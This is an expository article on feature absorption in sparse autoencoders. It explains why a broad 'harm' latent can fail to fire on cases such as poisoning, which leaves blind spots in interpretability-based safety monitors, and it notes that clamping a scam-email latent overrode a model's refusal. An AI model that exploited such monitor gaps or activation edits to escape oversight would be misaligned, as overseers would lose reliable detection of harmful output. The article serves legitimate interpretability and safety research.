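# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and the gaps it leaves in broad harm and ethics features

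## Sparse autoencoders, broad harm features and what absorption means

Feature absorption is a failure of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into many separately readable features. A feature that appears to detect a general concept, such as harm, fails to activate on some cases of that concept because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues coined the term in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found the effect on a spelling task in every SAE they tested. Absorption matters most when someone wants to rely on a single general detector. For example, a harm detector that activates on threats and theft but not on poisoning is of limited use for preventing a model from explaining poisons.

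### Activations, directions and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. This list, the token's activation, can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Work on SAEs mostly assumes that the model represents a concept as a direction in this space (the linear representation hypothesis), so that an activation is roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. But models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition. A high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so a model can use them to represent different concepts with only a little interference. Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret,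 and an SAE is an attempt to recover the concept directions.

The SAE is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on activations collected from the model. It computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\hat{a}$ is its reconstruction, and each entry of $f$ is one latent. A latent has two halves. Its row of $W_{enc}$, with its entry of $b_{enc}$, decides when it fires: the SAE multiplies the activation by that row, adds the bias and applies $\sigma$, typically a ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Its column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction whenever it fires. The two halves are separate sets of numbers, so a latent can write a perfectly clean direction for harm and still fire on only some of the texts in which the model represents harm.

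Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by $\lambda$. Without it, the SAE could rebuild each model activation from thousands of latents at once, and a reader would learn nothing from the result. Making the latent activations tiny and the decoder columns very long would shrink the penalty almost to zero without changing the reconstruction, so trainers fix the length of the columns or include that length in the penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents instead. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token.

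Neither term of the loss requires a latent to fire on every case of a concept, or to match a recognisable concept at all. Experiments have shown that latents often do match one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

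Both teams call these units "features", but it is clearer to reserve *feature* for a concept that the language model represents and *latent* for a unit of the SAE, which may or may not track such a concept. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The model evidently represents the other boroughs somehow, but the SAE has no dedicated latents for them. Absorption is a subtler mismatch, because the latent exists and tracks its feature most of the time.

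### How a latent gets its label

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. When there are millions of latents, a language model has to read the passages instead. In the standard method, which Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model writes a description of the latent based on passages that activate it. It then uses that description to predict which passages activate the latent in a test set that mixes activating passages with random ones.

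All of this starts from passages on which the latent fired. If a latent fires on threats and theft, its examples will show threats and theft, and "harm" is a reasonable name for what they share. If it doesn't fire on poisoning, its examples will include no passages about poisoning. The prediction test is unlikely to expose the gap either, because few random passages are about poisoning. Templeton and colleagues said openly that, because latents are so rarely active, they treated not firing as the default and firing as the thing to explain. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) raise the objection in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using harmful requests as their example. The activating texts of a latent with that label cannot show whether it fires on all harmful requests.

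Templeton and colleagues showed for several latents that the concept was present when the latent fired strongly. They had trouble measuring whether the latent fired whenever the concept was present, because it is hard to produce text about a concept without skewing the sample. Instead, they did a basic check and found that their Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), members of the same team had Claude search 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts. Their preliminary finding was that several latents together seem to represent a broad topic, though they could not tell whether this explains all the cases where a latent failed to fire.

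Tian and colleagues had a language model write ten new passages resembling a latent's activating examples, then measured the fraction on which the latent fired, which they call its sensitivity. Of the 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on the automated test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to fire on at least half of the passages that should have activated them.

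### The appeal of one broad harm latent

Templeton and colleagues picked out a set of Claude 3 Sonnet latents that they considered relevant to safety, including latents for security holes and backdoors in code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, scam emails and biological weapons. They also asked the model for instructions to synthesise methamphetamine and estimated which latents contributed most to the word "cannot" at the start of its reply. The top contributor was a much broader latent, which they describe as a general harm-related feature and which was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

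Such a latent is appealing as a monitor because a safety team could watch one number per token and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. It would also take little work to set up. The SAE only has to be trained once, and Templeton and colleagues report that finding a relevant latent then typically takes one prompt or a few, whereas a conventional classifier may need its own dataset for each concept.

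The same latent is a tempting target for edits because there is only one number to change. *Clamping* replaces a latent's activation with a fixed value while the model runs, and the later layers continue from the altered reconstruction. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the scam-email latent to ten times its observed maximum, the model wrote a scam email it otherwise refused to write. *Ablation* is clamping to zero. *Steering* here means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations, whether or not any latent fires.

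The monitor and any ablation edit both depend on the latent firing wherever the model represents harm. If the latent is zero, the monitor raises no alarm, and setting the latent to zero changes nothing.

Templeton and colleagues hoped that access to such latents would one day let people reliably detect and stop help with biological weapons, but they wrote that their results do not show any of the latents to be useful for safety. They said they had not established that their latent for code errors covers all errors, and they suspected that there were many latents for different kinds. They also listed messy splitting of concepts as one way an SAE might mislead, though they had seen no evidence of it.

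### Splitting and absorption in an invented case

Suppose an SAE has a latent whose strongest examples are threats and thefts, and researchers have labelled it "harm". It doesn't activate on texts about poisoning somebody, but a different latent, labelled "poisoning", does. Harm is the parent feature and poisoning is the child, because every text about poisoning somebody is also about harm.

This is absorption, and it differs from *feature splitting*, an older observation that Chanin and colleagues trace to Bricken and colleagues. After splitting, the SAE would have separate latents for threats, theft and poisoning instead of a general harm latent, and anyone who wanted to detect harm could use them all together. In a real example from Templeton and colleagues, a "San Francisco" latent in their SAE of about one million latents corresponds to two latents in the SAE of four million and eleven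 in the largest. Splitting is inconvenient for anyone who wants a single number, but the latents' labels remain accurate.

In *feature absorption*, the general latent keeps its general label but stops firing on some of the cases that label covers. The poisoning latent now writes both the poisoning direction and the harm direction, so the reconstruction is correct even though the harm latent contributes nothing. The code is sparser because one latent fires instead of two, and Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss in a simple setting. Their real example is a latent for words that start with S, which fails to fire on "short".

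| Text | One latent per feature | After splitting | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | harm | threats | harm |
| A theft | harm | theft | harm |
| A poisoning | harm and poisoning | poisoning | poisoning, which also writes the harm direction |

In the last column, the harm latent is the *main latent*, meaning the latent (or sometimes the small set of latents) that best classifies the concept, and the poisoning latent is the *absorbing latent*. In *partial absorption*, which is milder, the harm latent still fires on poisoning, but only weakly. Karvonen and colleagues extended the original measurement to include partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction.

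A broad harm latent may fail to fire on a passage about poisoning for reasons other than absorption. Its label may be too broad. For example, the latent may track only crimes that involve a confrontation, even though its examples happened to look like harm in general. Or the model may not represent the passage as harmful, as could happen with a dry table of toxic doses. Showing absorption also requires evidence that the harm direction is present in the activation and that the poisoning latent carries it.

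### Counting the misses

Suppose that somebody labels 1,000 texts by hand and finds 100 harmful and 900 harmless. Of the harmful ones, 20 concern poisoning. The invented harm latent might produce these counts:

| | Latent fires | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20, all poisoning |
| Harmless (900) | 5 | 895 |

*Recall* is the share of true cases that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its detections that are true, here 80 of 85, or 94%. A researcher who reads only texts on which the latent fires sees the left-hand column and correctly concludes that its detections are nearly always true. The 20 misses are in the other column, among 915 silent texts, so a random sample of silent texts would contain about one miss in 46. Recall also depends on the mix of texts. If all the harmful texts in a collection were about poisoning, the same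 latent would have a recall of zero.

Anthropic uses "specificity" and "sensitivity" for what statisticians would normally call precision and recall. Tian and colleagues' measure of sensitivity is narrower than recall. The invented latent could score well on it, because a language model shown examples of threats and thefts will mostly write more threats and thefts. Tian and colleagues class absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, but their test can reveal it only where the generated texts include the absorbed cases.

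Precision can also be poor. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the Golden Gate Bridge latent is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already noted that weak activations fit the label less well, but argued that the strongest ones have the most effect on the model. For a monitor, raising the activation threshold improves precision but lowers recall, and no threshold above zero can catch a text on which the latent does not activate at all.

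To show that the activations contained the harm direction, researchers need a detector that does not depend on the SAE. This is usually a *linear probe*, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations. It computes a score $w \cdot a + b$, and its weights $w$ give a direction for the concept. Because it uses the whole activation, a probe trained on a good range of harmful texts could catch the 20 poisoning cases that the harm latent misses. However, probes need labelled data and can pick up information that the model does not use.

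A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe that can use only $k$ latents (or neurons). With $k = 1$, it would pick the harm latent and miss the same 20 texts. With $k = 2$, it could add the poisoning latent and recover them. This jump in recall would show that the second latent carries part of the concept, but feature splitting would also produce a jump, so telling the two apart requires examining which directions the second latent writes.

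### What each kind of evidence can show

Absorption is hard to test for in harm features because counting a latent's misses requires agreement on which texts are harmful, and people disagree about that. Much of the strongest evidence therefore comes from toy models and spelling tasks. In toy models, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can prove or directly observe that sparse training produces gaps, but this does not show how common the gaps are in real language models. Spelling tasks use real models, and researchers can count the misses because every word has a known first letter. Extending the spelling results to moral categories is still an inference.

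Studies of harm-related latents address the question more directly. They can show that a latent misses harmful texts, but showing that a specific latent has taken over the harm direction on those texts takes a further experiment, and few studies appear to have measured this directly. Trials of monitors and edits measure the practical damage, whatever its cause. A monitor that misses poisoning because its label was too broad fails as badly as one that misses it because of absorption, but the two problems need different fixes.

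## Theory and toy models: why sparse training leaves gaps

An SAE's architecture doesn't prevent a harm latent from firing on all harmful text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) that a single ReLU latent can fire on every case of a concept and on nothing else if and only if one flat boundary in activation space separates those cases from everything else. So if a linear probe can separate harmful from harmless text perfectly, a latent with the probe's weights could do the same. But these theorems cover only what a latent can represent, not what training finds. The training loss explains absorption. Chanin and colleagues show that, in a simple case, the loss is lower when the parent latent has a gap.

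### One parent and one child

Let $f_1$ be the direction for harm, the parent feature, and $f_2$ the direction for poisoning, the child. The proof assumes the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, so $f_1 \cdot f_1 = f_2 \cdot f_2 = 1$ and $f_1 \cdot f_2 = 0$. Each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Because poisoning implies harm, only three activations are possible: $0$ when neither feature is present, $f_1$ for harm other than poisoning, and $f_1 + f_2$ for poisoning. The SAE has one latent for each of the two features and no biases. Any other features have their own latents, which don't interfere.

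A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Harm latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Poisoning latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When $\delta = 0$, each latent detects and reconstructs its own feature. As $\delta$ rises, the harm latent responds less to poisoning, and the poisoning latent adds more of the harm direction to the reconstruction.

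When the activation is $f_1$, the harm latent fires at 1, the poisoning latent stays at 0, and the reconstruction is $f_1$, whatever the value of $\delta$. When the activation is $f_1 + f_2$, the harm latent fires at

$$\text{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2)\big) = 1 - \delta$$

and the poisoning latent fires at 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

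The harm latent contributes less of the harm direction, but the poisoning latent makes up the difference exactly, so reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The first term of the loss therefore doesn't favor a harm latent that works over one that doesn't.

The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the activations of the latents. They sum to $2 - \delta$ on poisoning, to 1 on other harm and to 0 elsewhere. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of poisoning and $p_{10}$ the probability of harm without poisoning, the expected cost is

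$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls at a rate of $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises, so full absorption has the lowest loss as long as poisoning sometimes occurs and the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is above zero. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the saving but doesn't reverse it.

### The arithmetic for harm and poisoning

Suppose that harm is present on 5% of tokens and poisoning on 1%. Then $p_{11} = 0.01$ and $p_{10} = 0.04$.

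| | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm latent on other harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm latent on poisoning | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harm direction written by the poisoning latent | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected cost | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost with unit-length columns | 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.054 |

Full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by a sixth, from 0.06 to 0.05. The harm latent then doesn't fire on a fifth of all harmful tokens, so its recall is 80%. If a monitor counts any activation above zero, this drop in recall happens all at once, when $\delta$ reaches 1 and the monitor misses every poisoning token. At $\delta = 0.9$, it still catches them all, because the harm latent fires on each one at a tenth of its normal strength.

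The last row of the table deals with a possible objection. In the proof, the poisoning latent's decoder column gets longer as $\delta$ rises, from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$, and a longer column allows a smaller activation. Trainers normally close this loophole, so the saving might be an artefact. It isn't, although it does shrink. If the column has to have length 1, the poisoning latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same thing, and the cost on a poisoning token becomes

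$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls monotonically from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. The incentive remains, at a little under three-fifths of its original size.

Some SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. The endpoint is still full absorption, because one latent then fires on poisoning instead of two. But the count stays at two for every $\delta$ below 1, so a small step towards absorption doesn't reduce the penalty, which falls only when the harm latent switches off.

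### The mismatch between encoder and decoder

Absorption changes the harm latent's encoder row and the poisoning latent's decoder column. The encoder row gains a negative component along the poisoning direction, and the decoder column becomes a mix of poisoning and harm. The harm latent's decoder column and the poisoning latent's encoder row remain perfect.

This makes the fault easy to overlook. The harm latent's decoder column will match the direction of a harm probe very closely, even if the latent never activates on texts about poisoning. Comparing each latent's encoder and decoder directions is more informative. Under full absorption, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) drops from 1 to about 0.71 for both latents. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use this asymmetry to detect absorption, but caution that it could have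 other causes. One proposed remedy is to remove the asymmetry by forcing the encoder and decoder to share their weights. The asymmetry also means that ablating the harm latent and steering along its direction can have quite different effects on a text about poisoning.

### Several kinds of harm

The proof covers one child, whereas harm has many. The same algebra extends to several children, though Chanin and colleagues do not work this case out. Suppose the children have directions $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, all at right angles to one another and to the harm direction, and that no two occur on the same token. Give the harm latent the encoder row $f_1 - \sum_i \delta_i c_i$ and give each child latent the decoder column $c_i + \delta_i f_1$. Reconstruction is again perfect, and the expected cost is

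$$p_0 + \sum_i p_i\,(2 - \delta_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of child $i$ and $p_0$ is the probability of harm that belongs to none of the children. Each $\delta_i$ has its own term, so the loss falls with every additional absorption, and absorbing a common kind of harm saves more than absorbing a rare one.

For example, suppose that poisoning, theft, threats and fraud each occur on 1% of tokens and have their own latents, and that miscellaneous harm occurs on another 1%. Absorbing all four lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.09 to 0.05. The harm latent then fires only on the miscellaneous cases, a fifth of harmful tokens. If those cases are varied enough, researchers might still label the latent "harm", even though it misses most harmful text. The danger is smaller if the remaining cases are all about vandalism, because researchers would probably label the latent "vandalism" and not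 rely on it as a general detector.

Real kinds of harm also overlap. A text may describe poisoning someone in order to rob them. If the poisoning and theft latents have both fully absorbed harm, each adds the harm direction, so the reconstruction contains it twice. The harm latent can't correct this, because its ReLU prevents negative activations. For perfect reconstruction, the $\delta$ values of any children that occur together must sum to at most 1. With $\delta = 0.5$ for each, the harm latent would fire at half strength on poisoning alone or theft alone, and not at all on a text that combined them. Frequent overlap between kinds of harm should therefore limit how much any one of them can absorb, but it could also cause the harm latent to miss the worst cases.

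### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on assumptions that don't always hold in a language model. It assumes that the child feature never occurs without the parent, which is true by definition for "short" and words that start with S but often false for poison and harm. It also assumes that feature directions are orthogonal. Under superposition, they are only roughly orthogonal, and each small overlap adds an error that the proof leaves out. Finally, the proof gives every feature the same strength whenever it is present, although one text can be far more harmful than another.

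The fourth assumption is that the SAE learns weights from the single family that $\delta$ describes. The proof shows that the loss within this family is lowest at the absorbed end, but weights outside it might have a lower loss still, and training might stop somewhere else. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge this by concluding that gradient descent favours absorption provided that the SAE learns weights of this form or is limited to them. Experiments are needed to show whether it does learn them.

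### Four features in fifty dimensions

Chanin and colleagues tested this with a toy model. They gave four features random, mutually perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. The parent feature was present with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05 each, and any feature present had strength 1. Each training input was the sum of the directions of the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs, with an L1 penalty weighted at 0.00003.

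When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Each latent matched one feature in both its encoder row and its decoder column.

They then made the child feature occur only when the parent did, changing nothing else and keeping its overall rate at 5% of inputs. The SAE trained on these inputs showed full absorption. The parent latent kept a perfect decoder column but fired only when the parent was present without the child. The child latent's decoder column combined the parent and child directions. The two unrelated features still had clean latents.

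The SAE had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain the gap. Rarity can't explain it either, because the child was equally common in both runs. With the parent on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the parent latent missed a fifth of its cases, the same share as in the harm example. The experiment also answers part of the worry about the proof, because training reached the $\delta$ family without the weights being constrained to it. But the problem was very easy, with far more dimensions than features and no superposition.

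### Varying strength and partial absorption

In the next experiment, the strength of the parent feature varied around 1 (with a variance of 0.1), while the other features stayed fixed. The SAE's weights still showed the absorption pattern, but the absorption was partial, and the parent latent sometimes fired when the child feature was present. The table gives the sample inputs that Chanin and colleagues report, and those from a further experiment in which the child could sometimes occur without the parent.

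| Experiment | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Parent varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent varies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Parent varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child sometimes alone | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

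This happens because an absorbing latent writes its two directions in a fixed ratio. If harm is always present at strength 1 in poisoning texts, the poisoning latent can write exactly the right amount of it. If the strength varies, a fixed amount will be wrong most of the time, and the harm latent has to fire a little to make up the shortfall. Firing weakly still adds less to the sparsity penalty than firing at full strength would, so absorption keeps most of its advantage.

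The numbers fit this account closely. The parent latent adds 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90, which leaves 0.78 for the child latent to supply in both cases. When the strength is 0.75, the child latent already supplies slightly too much, so the parent latent is silent. The encoder row from the proof, with $\delta = 0.78$, gives exactly these three activations, because it subtracts $\delta$ from the parent's strength and sets negative results to zero.

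A partially absorbed latent is therefore a poor measure of how strongly its feature is present. In this toy model, when the parent feature's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.75, the parent latent's activation fell from 0.22 to 0. A harm latent that behaved this way would fire weakly on the most harmful poisoning texts and not at all on milder ones, even though the model represents substantial harm in both. It would also fire more weakly on a text about a serious poisoning than on one about an equally serious theft.

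### When the child can occur without the parent

In the other experiment in the table, the child no longer strictly implied the parent: it occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. All strengths were again fixed at 1. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. Chanin and colleagues describe the pattern in the weights as the same but less severe.

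Absorption now has a price. When the child occurs without the parent, the absorbing latent fires anyway and writes some of the parent direction into the reconstruction, where it doesn't belong. In the proof's family of weights, the squared error on such an input is $\delta^2$. If $p_{01}$ is the probability that the child occurs alone, weighing this error against the saving in the penalty gives a lowest loss at

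$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}}$$

or at 1 if the formula gives a larger number. The formula is an extension of the proof and does not come from the paper. It puts $\delta$ somewhere between 0 and 1 in many cases, so the parent latent fires weakly instead of falling silent. A heavier sparsity penalty increases the absorption, and more frequent appearances of the child alone reduce it.

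The formula is a guide to direction but not to size. With the penalty from the main toy experiment, it predicts a $\delta$ very close to zero, but the trained parent latent lost a third of its strength. Either the trained SAE had not reached the lowest loss or something outside the formula affected the result. In both cases, an analysis of the loss alone would have underestimated the absorption.

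### Absorption without an L1 penalty

TopK SAEs, one of the newer designs without an L1 penalty, keep the $k$ latents with the highest activations and set the rest to zero, so the only loss is the reconstruction error. A batch TopK SAE applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so an average of $k$ latents fire on each input. Both designs remove the incentive for absorption that the L1 penalty creates.

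Chanin and colleagues tested a batch TopK SAE on 12 orthogonal features. The parent feature was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those and no others, and each of the other ten features on 15% of inputs. They report using $k = 2$ (one caption gives 12, which would hardly limit an SAE with a latent for each feature). The absorption pattern was again very clear.

Their explanation is that absorption frees up a place for another latent, which improves the reconstruction. At these firing rates, an average input contains $0.4 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$ features, slightly more than the two latents allowed, so without absorption the SAE would have to leave some features out. If the child latent takes over the parent direction, the SAE needs only one latent for the pair, and the average falls to 1.90, within the limit. A cap on the number of active latents thus creates the same incentive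 as a penalty, at least when the cap is tight. Absorption can also remove a much larger share of the parent latent's activations here than in the earlier examples, because the child accounts for 60% of the parent's cases.

### Does training reach these solutions?

The toy models show that training can produce absorption even when there are few features and plenty of room. Two newer papers bear on what happens with more features or less room, and they suggest different answers.

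Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find a route to absorption that does not depend on an L1 penalty. Training can get stuck at partial minima, which are settings of the weights where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone brings no improvement. They prove that if an SAE could have a single latent that fires on every breed under a parent concept such as "dog", it could also have one latent that fires on a single breed and another that fires on the rest. They link such patterns to a more general theorem that a partial minimum exists for every achievable pattern that divides up the features and has at least one latent responding to several of them.

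The result helps explain why absorption might persist once it appears, but it doesn't predict how often training gets stuck or which breed will be the exception. It also relies on an approximation to the loss that holds when features are so rare that they mostly occur one at a time. Tang and colleagues also prove that an SAE with more latents than features can have many solutions with zero error under this approximation, some of which recover none of the true features.

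Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for absorption in a harder toy problem and found none. The experiment used 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight present at a time when none were nested. The share of features in parent-child pairs ranged from none to all across runs. There was good theoretical reason to expect absorption. The research agenda that proposed the experiment includes a proof that, for two nested features, the best possible dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the combined direction of parent and child, which is the same as full absorption with unit-length columns. The proof assumes that the activations are optimal for each input, whereas an SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder.

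In 200 training runs that followed the agreed protocol, and 3,300 more with a faster training method, no SAE recovered all the true features and no latent merged a pair of them. The SAEs reconstructed the inputs almost perfectly, but most of their latents matched no particular feature. In the 200 runs, the typical feature's closest latent had an average cosine similarity with it of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, and the density of active units was 10 to 28 times the true density. Doubling the training length at one setting made almost no difference.

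This is a real limit on the theory, because it shows that an SAE can end up far from the solution that an analysis of the loss would suggest. But it is weak evidence that absorption is rare. Absorption requires a latent that tracks the parent most of the time, and these SAEs had hardly any latents that tracked anything. Each nested child was also present on only about one input in a thousand, so absorbing its parent would have reduced the loss very little. Plascencia notes that the design can't separate the effect of nesting from that of this rarity. The test for merging would also have missed mild cases. The 95% experiment implies a decoder column with about a third of the parent direction mixed in, and such a column is still too close to the child's own direction to count as merged.

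The type of SAE may matter too. Plascencia tested only the basic design with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. On a different synthetic problem, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, Tang and colleagues also found that a basic ReLU SAE recovered none of the features by a strict standard, whereas a TopK SAE recovered about 85%. SAEs trained on language models have many latents that match recognisable concepts, so in that respect they resemble the small toy models more than the diffuse ones. Only measurements on language models can show how much absorption these SAEs contain.

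### A second meaning of the word

Some recent theory uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite failure. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, it means that several children collapse into the direction of their parent, so that an SAE represents apples, pears and bananas only as fruit. They suppose that $k$ children are present at once and that each one adds a distinctive part of size $\alpha$ to the shared parent direction. Coding every child separately costs $\lambda k$ when the penalty counts active latents. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

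$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This cannot happen when one child is present, because both codes use a single latent and the parent's code is less accurate. When two are present, it requires a penalty of at least $2\alpha^2$.

*HiPACE* distinguishes this kind of absorption from the kind that Chanin and colleagues measured, and the difference matters for a harm monitor. If poisoning and theft collapsed into harm, the harm latent would fire on both, and the monitor would lose only the ability to tell them apart. In the kind that Chanin and colleagues measured, the harm latent can fail to fire. The threshold in the formula doesn't rule out that failure, because in the proof for one parent and one child, any positive L1 penalty is enough.

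### From the toy models to harm

Harm differs from the cleanest toy model mainly because the implication is loose. The word "poison" appears in gardening articles, toxicology textbooks and fairy tales, often where nobody is doing anything wrong, so if an SAE has a latent for the word, that latent will often fire on harmless text. If half of its activations are harmless, the formula for loose implication gives a $\delta$ nineteen times smaller than if 95% of them are harmful. This suggests that a broad harm latent should fire weakly on its absorbed cases more often than it fails to fire, but the inference rests on toy models and algebra, and none of the experiments described so far involved harmful text.

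Poisoning could imply harm more strictly than it seems to, for two reasons. First, a latent might track the act of poisoning somebody instead of the word, and harm would nearly always accompany that act. Second, absorption depends on how often the two features occur together in the model's activations, which may not match human judgement. If the model represents some degree of harm whenever poison comes up, even in an article about weedkiller, then poisoning implies harm in the activations the SAE is trained on, and the conditions for strong absorption are present.

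In practice, a latent that fires weakly may not be much better than one that doesn't fire at all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use a set-based definition of absorption, in which the parent latent fails to fire on part of the child concept. By that definition, a harm latent at 0.22 has not been absorbed, because it is above zero. But a monitor will usually have a threshold above zero to limit false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, a latent that fires at 0.67 on poisoning still triggers the alarm, and one that fires at 0.22 does not, so the monitor misses the harm even though the latent is only partially absorbed.

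Some SAEs apply their own cut-off before a monitor reads the activations. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest latents, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues use the term rank interference for cases where a latent with a positive score is dropped because others are stronger. A harm latent weakened by partial absorption could easily be dropped this way, particularly on a long, detailed passage that activates many specific latents at once. These predictions about how weak firing and thresholds combine would need testing on SAEs whose harm latents researchers had already examined for partial absorption.

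## Spelling experiments: absorption measured where the right answer is known

Chanin and colleagues tested real language models on first letters because every token made up of English letters has exactly one right label. The task also meets the proof's requirement that the child always implies the parent. Gemma-2-2B, the small open Google model used in most of the experiments, is good at naming the first letter of both short and long tokens, although it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer.

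### How the experiments worked

Chanin and colleagues posted the paper in 2024 and presented it as an oral at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They used Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models and released. They studied all of its SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents (16k and 65k) for the model's residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. They also trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, to check whether absorption also occurred outside Gemma Scope.

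Each prompt contained a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word with the letter left blank. The researchers recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens. They tested the probes and the SAEs on the remaining 20%, using the probes as the reference.

To find the main latent for each letter, they compared every latent's encoder row with the probe's direction. One latent, or at most two, stood out clearly for each letter, and a k-sparse probe with $k = 1$ gave nearly identical results. They scored these latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The invented harm latent with 94% precision and 80% recall would score 0.86. No SAE matched the F1 of the linear probes.

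They also needed to know which latents the model relies on when it names the letter. For this they ablated a latent and measured the change in

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g$ is the model's final score for each capital letter and $y$ is the right one. A large fall in $m$ means that the model has become less confident in the right letter compared with the other 25. An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so they added the missing part back to make sure that inserting the SAE did not itself change the model's answer.

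### A latent for S that misses "short"

In one Gemma Scope SAE (layer 3, 16k latents, L0 of 59), latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt containing several such words, it fired on all of them except "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of that word, such as "SHORT", so anyone reading its examples would label it as a latent for "short" and have no reason to connect it with spelling.

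However, latent 1085 also adds some of the S direction. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so the two latents add similar amounts.

Chanin and colleagues then ablated the latents on "short" one at a time. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6 on $m$, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Latent 1085 also writes many other things about the word, so to test whether the S direction was responsible, they removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder column and repeated the ablation. The effect disappeared, which shows that the model was relying on latent 1085 for the S direction and not for anything else it writes.

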